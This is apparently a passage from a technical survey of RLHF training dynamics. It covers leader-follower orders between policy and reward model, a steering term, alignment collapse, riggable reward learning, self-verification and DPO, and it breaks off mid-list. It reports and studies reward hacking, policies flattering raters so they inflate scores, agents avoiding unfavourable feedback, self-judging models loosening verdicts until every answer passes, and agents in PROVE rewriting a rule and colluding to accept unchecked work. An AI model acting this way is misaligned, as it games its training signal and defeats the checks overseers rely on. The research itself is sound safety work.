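Gauthier and colleagues make the policy the leader, so it accounts for how the reward model will respond. They take this order from *STA-RLHF* (Makar-Limanov and colleagues, 2024). By their description, *STA-RLHF* uses nested gradient steps but does not work out how the policy's answers change the refitted reward model. *PARL* (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) reverses the order by putting the reward model in the outer problem.

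For Garrido-Merchán, the leader is the designer, who chooses the reward model and the size of the KL penalty before the policy trains. On this view, a policy that hacks its reward is like a contractor who profits from a badly written contract, and the KL penalty is like a clause that limits the damage.

In the earlier example, the flawed answer has a score of 10 and a true quality of −5. A leading reward model minimises its error on the answers that the trained policy will write. The flaw appears in one answer in 1,000 before training and in 89% afterwards, so correcting its score in advance greatly lowers the reward model's loss. A leading policy maximises the score that its answers will have after people label them and the reward model is refitted. If the refit corrects the flawed answer's score to −5, the policy gains nothing by writing it.

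*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, by Gauthier and colleagues, uses the same terms for a different game, in which one policy moves first and a second policy responds. Both players are generators, so the method doesn't settle whether a policy or its reward model should lead.

### One algorithm for each order

Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*, built one algorithm with the policy as leader and another with the reward model as leader. In both, a simulated robot learns from recordings of an expert, and the reward model trains towards a score of 0 on the policy's behaviour and $k$ on the expert's. If $p_\pi$ and $p_E$ are the probabilities of a behaviour under the policy and the expert, the loss is lowest at

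$$R^*=k\,\frac{p_E}{p_E+p_\pi}$$

which is $k$ times the output of the optimal GAN discriminator. With these rankings alone, the objectives are opposed. Developers can add rankings of other behaviours, which give the reward model an accuracy objective as well.

When the policy leads, the algorithm trains the reward model almost to completion on the current policy's behaviour, then updates the policy for a few steps. When the reward model leads, the algorithm trains it on the behaviour of every policy so far, so the reward model changes slowly and the policy adapts to it.

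On five simulated robots, with one expert recording each, neither version was clearly better. The policy-led version reached 87% to 99% of the expert's return, and the reward-led version reached 93% to 101%. A clear difference appeared when Sikchi and colleagues changed the task after 100,000 steps of training Hopper, the one-legged robot. When new recordings showed the expert hopping backwards, the policy-led version adapted faster because its reward model had no old rankings to unlearn. When the robot became 20% heavier, the reward-led version adapted faster because the goal had not changed and its reward model had learned from a wider range of behaviour.

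Both algorithms leave out the term for how the follower would respond to a change by the leader, so these results don't measure the value of foresight. The two versions differ in how fast each model trains and how much old data the reward model keeps.

### The steering term

Gauthier and colleagues derive the missing term for a leading policy, starting with a reward model that learns from ratings of single answers. The reward model's loss $L$ is its average squared error on the policy's answers plus a penalty $\Omega(\phi)$ on its parameters $\phi$, such as weight decay.

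**1. How the refit responds.** At the refitted parameters $\phi^*(\theta)$, the gradient $\nabla_\phi L$ is zero. It must stay zero when $\theta$ changes a little, which determines how far $\phi^*$ moves:

$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}L,\qquad H=\nabla^2_{\phi\phi}L$$

**2. The total gradient.** The policy's objective changes directly with $\theta$ and indirectly through $\phi^*$:

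$$\nabla_\theta J+\left(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_\phi J$$

Ordinary RLHF follows only the first part. The second part, the steering term, has the same form as the correction that Zheng and colleagues gave to a leading actor.

**3. A bonus for each answer.** The policy affects $L$ only through the answers it writes, so we can split the steering term into contributions from single answers. Let $\ell(y)=\tfrac12(r_\phi(y)-U(y))^2$ be the loss on answer $y$. The influence function $\mathcal I(y)=-H^{-1}\nabla_\phi\ell(y)$ measures how the refitted parameters would shift if $y$ counted slightly more in the training data. Following the total gradient is then the same as ordinary policy training with the reward

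$$\tilde r(y)=r_\phi(y)+\langle\bar g,\mathcal I(y)\rangle$$

where $\bar g$ is the average of $\nabla_\phi r_\phi$ over the policy's answers, the direction in which the parameters would have to move to raise the average score fastest. An answer earns a bonus if training on it would raise the scores of the policy's answers in general.

**4. A simpler version.** Computing $H^{-1}$ is impractical for a large network. Gauthier and colleagues replace $H$ with the identity matrix, $\bar g$ with the gradient for the answer itself, and $\phi^*$ with the current parameters. Since $\nabla_\phi\ell=(r-U)\nabla_\phi r$, the bonus becomes

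$$-(r_\phi(y)-U(y))\,\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)\|^2$$

This term is negative for overrated answers and positive for underrated ones. It is largest for answers whose score would change most in a single training step. Foresighted policy optimisation (FPO) adds it to the policy's reward with a weight $\gamma$.

With $c=\gamma\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)\|^2$, the reward under FPO is

$$(1-c)\,r_\phi(y)+c\,U(y)$$

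so the simpler version mixes true quality into the score. At $c=1$, the policy would train on true quality itself. The formula therefore needs an outside signal for every answer it corrects, and the signal now reaches the policy without passing through the reward model.

The exact steering term also depends on $U$, through $\nabla_\phi\ell$, and there is a simple reason to expect it to help. Suppose that the reward model can raise or lower all its scores by the same amount and that $\Omega$ is zero. Its loss is lowest only when its errors average zero, so after every refit

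$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r_{\phi^*}(y)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[U(y)\right]$$

Apart from the KL penalty, a leading policy therefore maximises average true quality, even if the reward model is too simple to score every answer correctly. This argument fails for the Bradley-Terry loss, because comparisons determine only the gaps between scores. Gauthier and colleagues still extend their steering term to comparisons between the policy's answer and one from a reference model.

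Anticipating the other player's response can also stop circling. Garrido-Merchán gives an example with payoffs $xy$ and $-xy$, where $x$ and $y$ both start at 0.5 and the step size is 0.1. After 50 ordinary steps, the distance from the solution grows from 0.707 to 0.907. If the first player anticipates one step by the second, the distance instead falls to 0.502.

### Alignment collapse

Without the steering term, training can lead to what Gauthier and colleagues call alignment collapse. The policy exploits errors in the reward model, developers retrain the reward model on the resulting answers, and the policy ends up far from what people want.

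A made-up example shows how this can happen even with perfect labels. The policy outputs a number $x$ with true quality $U(x)=10-(x-2)^2$, so the best output is 2. The reward model can only represent straight lines through the origin, $r(x)=\phi x$. After every small policy step, developers refit it to the true quality of the current output, which gives $\phi=U(x)/x$. The policy's objective includes a penalty of $0.02x^2$ on large outputs instead of a KL penalty.

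Suppose the policy starts at the best output, 2. The reward model scores it correctly at 10, with a slope of 5. An ordinary policy increases its output because the reward model's line gives 2.1 a score of 10.5. The refit corrects that score to 9.99, but the slope is still positive, so the policy continues. It settles at $x=5$, where the true quality is 1, because the slope there has fallen to 0.2 and exactly balances the penalty for a larger output.

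A policy that leads would compare the scores after each refit, which equal $U(x)$. It would settle at $x=1.96$, where quality is almost 10. The steering term is −5 at $x=2$, which cancels the misleading slope.

The reward model's error at the final output is zero, so more labels for that output would change nothing. Each refit corrects the score of the latest output, but by then the policy has moved to the next overrated one. Gauthier and colleagues describe this pattern, but they also write that retraining reinforces the errors that the policy exploits. The first description fits their model better because the labels in it are always right, so retraining corrects those errors.

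They prove a related result in many dimensions for a linear reward model that trains in small steps on only the latest output. Under some conditions, the policy stays on the line set by the reward model's random starting weights and settles past the best point on that line.

In the made-up example, an ordinary policy without foresight would also settle at 1.96 if the reward model could represent a curve and had labels for at least three different values of $x$, because the model would then fit $U$ exactly.

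### Simulations

Gauthier and colleagues tested FPO in a simulation where the policy outputs 10 numbers. True quality has a maximum of 10, reached when the first two numbers are 2.5 and the rest are 0. The reward model is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy takes 15 steps, and the reward model then trains on the latest 50 outputs, five of which are new.

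The ordinary policy first moved towards the best output and then drifted away. The policy trained with FPO converged close to the best output across five random seeds. However, only the FPO policy's reward included the true quality of each output, so its better result could have come from foresight, the extra information, or both.

Two further experiments changed the reward model without letting the policy anticipate its updates. Widening the reward model's hidden layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse. Enlarging the store of past outputs from 1 to 500 didn't reliably prevent it, but keeping every output brought the policy close to the best one. A store of 500 covers only the latest 100 rounds, so the reward model can still forget what it learned near the start.

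Retraining thus does not inevitably cause alignment collapse. Wolf and colleagues' policies, which lacked foresight, also improved over several rounds of RLHF, and they improved most when the reward model trained on the comparisons from every round.

### A language model

For a more realistic test, Gauthier and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. A frozen copy of the same model stood in for human labellers and preferred whichever answer it assigned a higher probability. The reward model was a separate pretrained network, and they trained only its final layer.

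For each of 500 prompts, the policy wrote eight short answers. Ordinary RLHF chose the answer with the highest score, while FPO added the correction to each score before choosing the highest. The policy then trained to make the chosen answer more likely, and the reward model trained on the frozen model's comparison of that answer with a reference answer.

The first version of FPO used the frozen model's preferences to compute the correction, so it needed labels for all eight candidates. The second version estimated the correction from the reward model's latest update. For example, if an update lowers an answer's score from 7 to 5, the score was probably too high and may still be too high. When comparing two answers, the estimate uses the change in the gap between their scores. This estimate had the same sign as the true error about 93% of the time.

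Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained models' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test that asks about common misconceptions.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties | Win rate with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with labels for every candidate, against ordinary RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% | 61.3% |
| FPO with estimated correction, against ordinary RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% | 52.5% |
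| FPO with labels, against FPO with estimates | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.78% | 63.1% |

The second comparison is the fairer test of foresight because both methods had the same labels. The advantage in this comparison is small. The one-sided test that Gauthier and colleagues used gives a p-value of 0.029, and a two-sided test would give 0.057. These values reflect only the variation between questions. All the training runs used one random seed, so a run with a different seed might give a different result.

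Factors other than foresight could also explain the first version's larger advantage. The frozen model that supplied the labels was also the policy's starting point, so the correction favoured answers to which the original model gave high probability, and may have acted partly like a KL penalty. The first version also declined to answer some of the questions that Gauthier and colleagues quote, including one about how much of the brain people use. They told the judge to penalise confident falsehoods, so caution may account for some of the wins. They compared the three trained models only with one another, so their results do not show whether any of them was more truthful than the original.

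The theory's assumptions hold only in part. The derivation requires $L$ to be strongly convex in $\phi$, meaning bowl-shaped, so that there is exactly one best refit. Gauthier and colleagues checked 81 points during training in the 10-number simulation, and $L$ was not strongly convex at any of them. The correction computed with $H^{-1}$ still pointed in nearly the same direction as the simpler version, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956, where 1 means identical directions. This supports using the simpler version, but it doesn't validate the full formula, which assumes convexity.

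The language-model test comes closer to meeting the convexity assumption because only the reward model's last layer was trained. But each model received only 125 updates, and the updates alternated at the same rate, so the reward model never fully adapted to the policy as a follower would.

### Agents that choose what they learn

The case for foresight assumes that the policy can't change the labels. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that can influence what they learn about their own reward. Its example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and then adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker gives a reward of 10, and success as a doctor gives 1. If the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", a child who maximises the eventual reward asks the mother, and so chooses the goal instead of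 learning it.

A learning process is riggable if an agent can change the average of the reward functions it might end up with through its actions, and unriggable if it can't. Being uninfluenceable is a stricter condition, in which facts about the world determine the reward function and the agent only discovers them. For example, if the agent learns its reward function by asking one of two parents, and the parents always agree, asking either of them reveals the same fact.

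Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. For example, a coin flip might decide whether an agent plays white or black at chess, with a reward for winning. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it earns the reward when its opponent wins. Either way, each reward function has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent gains by swapping, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

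An agent in a riggable process may even choose an action that is worse under every reward function it could adopt. If asking the mother reduces the reward by 1, the child still asks her, because that yields 9 while asking the father yields 1, even though asking the mother is worse for both a future banker and a future doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process has some relabelling of the possible rewards that produces this kind of sacrifice, and that no unriggable process has one.

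Another experiment used agents trained on a small grid, with money in one square and a stethoscope in another. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that hasn't asked anyone counts each reward at half its value. It was compared with a "counterfactual" agent, whose goal is whatever the mother would say if asked, regardless of what the agent does. In the table, the mother's answer counts as the correct goal.

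| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Reward by its own count | Reward by the correct goal | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", both known in advance | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor", known in advance | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to give either answer | Asks the father, who is nearer, and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

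The second row is the most worrying for RLHF because the agent avoids feedback that it knows would lower its reward. All three agents plan over the whole episode, including the moment when the goal changes. An ordinary RLHF policy doesn't plan over future refits of the reward model. An advantage of leaving out the steering term is that the policy gets no credit for changing its future reward model.

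### Incentives that an outer loop can restore

This protection can disappear without any change to the policy's loss. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study systems that can do better by changing their own future data. For instance, a news recommender trained to predict clicks can become more accurate by learning to predict its users better or by making them more predictable. Krueger et al. call the incentive to change the data "hidden" if the training method doesn't lead the system to act on it.

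In one test, a model predicts two random numbers that each average zero. Predicting 0 for both minimizes the current error, but predicting more than 0.5 for the second number removes the variation from the first number at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting 0 for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per step. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number every time adds about 0.25 to that error and removes 1, for a total of about 1.25. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't learn to do this, because each update lowers only the current error.

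Population-based training can favor models that make their own future data easier to predict. It trains several copies of a model and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A copy that has made its future data easier to predict is therefore more likely to be kept. Krueger and colleagues found that adding this outer loop could make a model fail a test for this behavior that it had passed without the loop, although the loss was the same. In their simulated recommender, the outer loop also led to earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests.

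Chatbot developers could create a similar outer loop by accident. If they train several policies through several rounds of RLHF and keep the one with the highest final ratings, they select partly for any influence the policies had on their raters. This is an inference from simple tests by Krueger and colleagues, who did not study RLHF.

### When the policy can influence the labels

Whether foresight helps depends on what determines the labels. Let $\tilde U_\theta(y)$ be the rating that people give to answer $y$ after dealing with policy $\theta$. If the reward model's errors average zero after each refit, as before, a leading policy maximises the average of these ratings, and its gradient has two parts:

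$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\tilde U_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\tilde U_\theta(y)\right]$$

The first part makes highly rated answers more common, and the second changes how people rate any given answer. Gauthier and colleagues assume that ratings equal true quality, so the second part is zero and the first improves the answers.

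The second part can turn the argument for foresight into an argument against it. Suppose policy A writes answers worth 6, and people rate them correctly. Policy B writes answers worth 5 but flatters people until they rate everything 3 points too high. The reward model learns from these ratings to score 3 points too high as well.

| | Score of A's answers | Score of B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model fitted to ratings of A | 6 | 5 |
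| Reward model fitted to ratings of B | 9 | 8 |

An ordinary policy compares the scores within one row, and A scores higher in both rows. A leading policy compares A's score after a refit to A (6) with B's score after a refit to B (8). It therefore chooses B, although B's answers are worse.

These four numbers form a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Krueger and colleagues use the same structure in their second test, where an agent plays against its own past self. An agent that cares only about the present should always defect (the equivalent of choosing A here), but some algorithms learned to cooperate with their future selves.

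Comparisons remove this incentive, because people who rate everything 3 points too high still prefer the same answer in each pair. To gain from comparisons, the policy would have to change which kinds of answer people prefer.

Labels can also be wrong without anyone influencing the labellers. If people rate a persuasive but false answer at 8, a leading policy gains nothing by avoiding it, because the refit reward model will also score it highly. If the current reward model scored the answer at 3, FPO would treat it as underrated and make the policy learn the mistake faster.

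A third problem arises when people label only some of the outputs that count towards the policy's reward. For example, developers might label only English answers but use the reward model in every language. A policy that anticipates how the reward model will change could then gain reward by writing English answers that train the reward model to overrate the policy's answers in other languages.

FPO doesn't reward the policy for changing people's standards, because its derivation treats the rating of each answer as fixed. But the version with estimated corrections could amplify a shift in standards that has already begun, because it favours answers whose scores have just risen, whether the reward model was correcting a mistake or following a change in the labellers' standards. Gauthier and colleagues couldn't have observed this in their experiments, because their labeller was a frozen model.

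One safeguard, based on the counterfactual agent, is to collect labels from people whom the policy has had no chance to influence. Krueger and colleagues propose a similar safeguard called context swapping, which rotates several learners through separate copies of an environment so that none benefits from its own earlier influence. For RLHF, this could mean rotating policies between groups of labellers. Context swapping worked in their simple tests but not in the simulated recommender, so developers shouldn't rely on it alone.

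Foresight, which gives the policy credit for changing its future scorer, also conflicts with the purpose of iterative RLHF. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and developers retrain reward models precisely so that people can correct them during training. In the simulations, a larger reward model and a complete record of past labels both reduced alignment collapse without foresight. When labels depend on people who interact with the policy, these remedies are safer to try first.

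## Shared objectives: scorers that gain from a high score

A policy that anticipates its next reward model can gain by making its labellers more lenient. A language model that judges its own answers can gain the same way without influencing anyone, because each training step changes the judge along with the answers. Descriptions of such systems as "cooperative" run together three separate arrangements:

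- One reward for two models. The same quantity rewards the generator and the scorer, so $L=-J$. The two can be entirely separate networks.
- One set of parameters for two roles. A single network writes answers and judges them, so $\phi=\theta$. Developers can still reward it for different things in each role.
- One loss fitted to outside labels. The loss falls only when the network's scores agree with information from outside, such as human comparisons, and the same fit determines which answers it writes.

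In the numerical example, a shared objective brought both models to 2 instead of the ideal value of 10 because neither update used the ideal. Sharing parameters also raises the question of how training for one role affects the other.

### Better answers or looser judging

In Soft-SVeRL, Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on its own verdicts for each requirement in a prompt. Another model had turned the requirements into a checklist in advance. They measured true quality with IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check exactly.

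If $r_\theta(y)$ is the model's score for its own answer $y$, the gradient of its average score has the same two parts as when a policy can influence its raters:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(y)\right]$$

The first part makes high-scoring answers more common. The second raises the scores of answers the model already writes, and is zero when the verifier is separate and fixed.

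The reward alone can't distinguish the two kinds of improvement, as a made-up example shows.

| | Answers that are correct | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70% | 90% | 30% | 0.72 |
| Better answers | 80% | 90% | 30% | 0.78 |
| Looser judging | 70% | 90% | 50% | 0.78 |
| Every answer passed | 70% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

Looser judging also weakens the incentive to answer correctly. At the start, a correct answer earns 0.6 more than a wrong one on average. After the judging loosens, it earns 0.4 more, and once every answer passes, both earn the same.

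Dash and colleagues call the last row "always-yes collapse." When they trained the model on its own verdicts without safeguards, its IFEval accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400, while the measured reward rose.

One of the two causes they give is that the generator and the verifier share biases. The verifier is most likely to be overconfident about the answers that the generator writes most readily. It can therefore do well on a general set of test answers and still misjudge the current policy's answers, which are the ones that matter.

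The other cause is the coupled gradients in the formula above. Many training programs compute only the first part of the formula and treat the reward as a constant. Even then, an update to shared parameters can make the scorer more lenient as a side effect, and the reward does not penalize this.

Another experiment used a fixed copy of the untrained model as the verifier, which had the same biases but could not become more lenient. After 200 steps, IFEval accuracy was 73.83%, almost the same as at the start. This suggests that shared biases are enough to prevent improvement, but that a large decline requires the verifier to change. The comparison is rough because the two runs differed in length. With the same checklists and a fixed verifier from another model family, GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy reached 82.41% after 200 steps.

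### What stabilises self-verification

Dash and colleagues add several safeguards to the training:

- **Repeated votes.** The model judges each requirement several times, and the share of "yes" votes determines whether it passes. This reduces random error but not consistent bias.
- **Labelled examples.** The model also trains as a verifier on answers with known labels for each requirement. These are the only outside signal.
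- **Replay.** The model's own recent answers join the verifier's training data, with labels taken from its votes. A requirement counts as met if at least 75% of the votes are "yes" and as unmet if at most 37.5% are. With three votes, that means a "yes" label needs all three.
- **A penalty on "yes" votes.** If an answer fails its checklist overall, the penalty lowers the probability of "yes" for each requirement that received at least one such vote.

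With $\lambda_v$ and $\lambda_p$ as weights, the full objective is

$$J_{\text{gen}}+\lambda_v J_{\text{ver}}-\lambda_p J_{\text{part}}$$

where $J_{\text{gen}}$ rewards answers that pass, $J_{\text{ver}}$ rewards agreement with the labels, and $J_{\text{part}}$ is the rate of "yes" votes on the failed answers.

The penalty is crude because if an answer has the right number of bullet points but doesn't mention Paris, it also makes the correct "yes" on the bullet-point requirement less likely. This may be why a smaller penalty worked better.

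| Training, 100 steps | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.89% |
| Labelled examples, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.77% |
| Penalty weight reduced to 0.1 | 75.56% |
| Replay added | 76.27% |
| 8 votes instead of 3 | 77.02% |

Successive scores in the table differ by about four of IFEval's 541 prompts, so chance could partly explain the order of the variants. All four runs used labelled examples and some penalty, so they don't isolate the effect of either. They also lasted only 100 training steps, whereas the 55.1% figure comes from step 400, so it is unclear whether the safeguards prevent the collapse or postpone it.

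Fixed outside verifiers did much better. After 500 steps, accuracy was 84.20% with GPT-OSS-20B as the verifier and 85.00% with GPT-OSS-120B. Self-verification avoids running a second model, but in these experiments it missed most of the possible gain.

Replay can also reinforce the model's errors, because its labels repeat the model's own verdicts. If the model consistently accepts a certain fault, replay labels that fault as correct and trains the verifier to keep accepting it. Only the labelled examples can correct the error, and only if they include that fault.

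### One network with two rewards

A model can fill both roles without being paid for high verdicts. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs and to judge them, and used test cases to reward both. A program earns 1 if it passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. As verifier, the model sees two of its own programs, A and B, and gives each a score $v$ between 0 and 1. If $y$ is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, the verifier's reward is

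$$r_{\text{verif}}=\tfrac12\sum_{i\in\{A,B\}}\mathbb{1}\left[|v_i-y_i|\le0.2\right]\left(1-|v_i-y_i|\right)$$

The generator and verifier share parameters, but the verifier is rewarded for accuracy. It gets no reward for passing a wrong program, so looser judging alone no longer increases the reward.

Singh and colleagues found that this kind of training can still collapse in two ways. In one, which they call the safe bet collapse, the verifier gives every program a middling score. The bracketed condition in the formula prevents this by giving the verifier no reward when its score is more than 0.2 from the true value.

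Singh and colleagues explain the middling score as a way to avoid being badly wrong, but it is never the best choice on average. If a program has a 60% chance of being correct, then without the condition a score of 0.5 earns 0.5 on average and a score of 1 earns 0.6. An untrained verifier that can barely tell good programs from bad ones therefore gains little by choosing a score near 0 or 1. With the condition, the same two scores earn 0 and 0.6, so it gains much more. They also report that without the condition, a version that judged one program at a time collapsed as a program writer. The badly designed reward for judging programs had damaged the model's ability to write them, because both roles shared the same parameters.

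In their other collapse, the empty solution loop, the model writes blank programs. A blank program is obviously wrong, so the verifier almost always judges it correctly. Suppose the two rewards have equal weight. A model that solves 30% of its problems and earns 0.6 on average for judging gets a total of 0.9, while a model that writes only blank programs could get a total of 1, all of it from judging.

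To prevent this, Singh and colleagues train the verifier only on pairs that include at least one correct program. A model that writes only blank programs then gets no reward in either role. The rule also means that at least half of the programs the verifier sees in training are correct, so a verifier that gave every program the top score would get at least half of the maximum reward.

The model judges pairs because its scores for single programs were too high to be useful. On one problem, only 4 of 16 programs were correct, but an untrained Qwen model gave 12 of the 16 the top mark. In side-by-side comparisons, a correct, efficient program beat those that were too slow.

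The table shows gains in percentage points on three sets of programming problems. The middle column compares single answers with those of a model trained only to write programs. The last column compares the answers each model selects from 16 attempts, with a model trained to judge one program at a time as the baseline.

| Test | Single answer | Selected from 16 |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v5 | +2.9 | +6.5 |
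| LiveCodeBench v6 | +2.7 | +6.8 |
| CodeContests | +8.7 | +7.3 |

Training the model to judge programs also made it better at writing them, even though it wrote only four programs per problem in training, while the model trained only to write produced eight. The smallest gain, 2.7 points on LiveCodeBench v6, is weak evidence because it amounts to three or four of the benchmark's 131 problems.

Singh and colleagues also tried training the verifier on programs that the model had written before training began. That verifier did worse on all three tests, even though its labels were just as accurate. Christiano and colleagues' offline reward predictors had the same weakness, because their labels covered only early behaviour.

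### One reward for two agents

Conversely, agents with separate memories and tasks can share a single reward. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which two AI agents work together for ten episodes, using an environment built by Shi, Zhang and Yang. In each episode, each agent uses tools to solve its own task, and the two exchange messages and then accept or reject each other's work. Both receive 10 points each time either agent accepts correct work or rejects incorrect work.

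Each agent may also accept only after receiving the other agent's complete work log. A typical log has 3,000 to 17,000 characters, but in the main version of the game each agent can send only about 1,000, so the log doesn't fit and the only permitted verdict is to reject.

Suppose an agent's work is correct with probability $p$. Without the log, accepting it earns $10p$ points on average and rejecting it earns $10(1-p)$. The agents solve about 87% of their tasks, so accepting the work earns 8.7 points and rejecting it, as the rule requires, earns 1.3. If they solved 99%, accepting would earn 9.9 and rejecting would earn 0.1, so better agents have a stronger incentive to break the rule.

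The two agents here share a reward based on accuracy. This reward fails because a reviewer without evidence is most accurate when it accepts everything, and such a reviewer is right 87% of the time but catches no mistakes. A reviewer rewarded only for its own verdicts would face the same choice between $10p$ and $10(1-p)$, so sharing the reward doesn't cause the failure. Neither agent gains by getting bad work accepted, unlike the adversarial prover in some prover-verifier games.

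Agents learned to break the rule during the game, without any change to their parameters. After each episode, they were told whether their verdicts had been right and wrote a private note for later episodes. In 78% of the cases where the untrained model, Qwen3.6-27B, had followed the rule and was told its verdict was wrong, it wrote a note relaxing the rule. After such a note, it accepted without the log in the next episode 72% of the time. Both agents accepted without the log in 65.0% of episodes, which Luo and colleagues call collusion.

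Developers might try to fix the reward by adding a penalty for accepting bad work. Suppose a right verdict earns 1, a wrong rejection costs 1 and a wrong acceptance costs $1+\lambda$. Accepting without evidence still pays whenever

$$\lambda<\frac{4p-2}{1-p}$$

At $p=0.87$ the penalty $\lambda$ must exceed about 11, and at $p=0.99$ it must exceed 196. A penalty that is large enough for today's agents would therefore become too small as they improved.

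In PROVE, the training reward depends instead on whether the log arrived:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| Complete log not received | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is now the better verdict for any value of $p$. When the log can be sent, a correct verdict based on it earns more than a rejection without it, so always rejecting isn't the best strategy. A program checks whether the log arrived by searching the messages for its text, so the agents can't pass the check just by claiming that it was sent.

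Luo and colleagues also reward each type of action separately. A verdict receives its own reward from the table, and a message receives the average of the rewards for the two agents' verdicts. A private note receives the reward for that agent's next verdict. The steps an agent takes on its own task receive +1 if its answer is correct and −1 otherwise. During the game, the agents still see the old points and feedback, and the new reward is used only to update their parameters in training.

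After 192 training games of six episodes each, the agents colluded in 1.0% of episodes on ten unseen task sequences, down from 65.0% before training. Task success was 86.5%, down from 87.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. In a version of the game where the log could be sent, the trained agents accepted work 92.3% of the time after receiving the log, almost the same as before training. They still accepted some work without a complete log, though in many of these cases nearly all of the log had arrived.

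The reward for an agent's own task mattered because both agents use the same parameters. The table compares versions trained for the same short time and tested over six episodes.

| Training | Collusion | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | 85.8% |
| Four updates, with a reward for the agent's own task | 8.3% | 86.7% |
| Four updates, without it | 25.0% | 80.8% |

Training an agent only as a reviewer made it a worse worker, much as V1's faulty verifier reward made the program writer worse. Giving each role its own reward removed this problem.

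The trained agent also mostly followed the rule when its partner was untrained. It accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent with the same kind of partner. Collusion stayed at or near zero when Luo and colleagues reworded the rule or changed the message limit. But they tested only one environment, where a program can check the evidence. The method doesn't apply to rules that require judging whether the evidence is good enough.

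### Direct preference optimisation

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, the generator and the scorer are the same function. The method starts from the earlier formula for $\pi^*$, the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving it for the score gives

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the policy's probabilities sum to 1. So every policy is the best one for some score, and we can read that score off its probabilities. The term with $Z$ is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels from the gap between two scores in the Bradley-Terry model. If people preferred answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$, the loss is therefore

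$$L(\theta)=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)$$

This is the standard reward-model loss, with the policy's log-probability ratio as the score, so fitting the scorer to human labels trains the generator in the same step. SPIN's score has the same form, with the previous round's model as the reference.

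DPO has one set of parameters for both roles but no incentive for leniency. The loss depends only on gaps between scores, and the model couldn't raise every score anyway. With $r_\theta(y)=\beta\log(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, the fact that probabilities sum to 1 means that

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}\right]=1$$

If some scores rise above zero, others must fall below it. Always-yes collapse is impossible.

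Overoptimisation is still possible, as the 2024 study of scaling laws for DPO and similar methods found. The loss function suggests two reasons.

A modest preference can produce an extreme policy. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and people prefer A to B 80% of the time. The loss is lowest when the odds of A are $4^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta=1$ the policy gives A 80% of the time, but at $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, it gives B only about once in a million answers. If the data contain just one comparison of the two, the loss keeps falling as the odds of the preferred answer grow, so it has no minimum.

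The other is that the loss doesn't determine how often the policy gives answers outside the data. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C equally often and the only comparison favours A over B. A policy that gives A 10% of the time, B 0.1% and C 89.9% has a lower loss than the reference model, because A is now 100 times as likely as B. Yet it mostly gives C, which nobody has judged. A fixed reward model can also overrate an answer outside its training data, but reinforcement learning has to sample that answer before it can exploit the error. DPO can make such an answer common without producing it in training, so developers may see the problem only when they test the policy.

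### Models that write their own labels

DPO needs new comparisons if it is to continue past its first dataset. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had the model supply them. They fine-tuned Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer out of 5. The resulting model then repeated three steps:

1. It wrote four answers to each new prompt.
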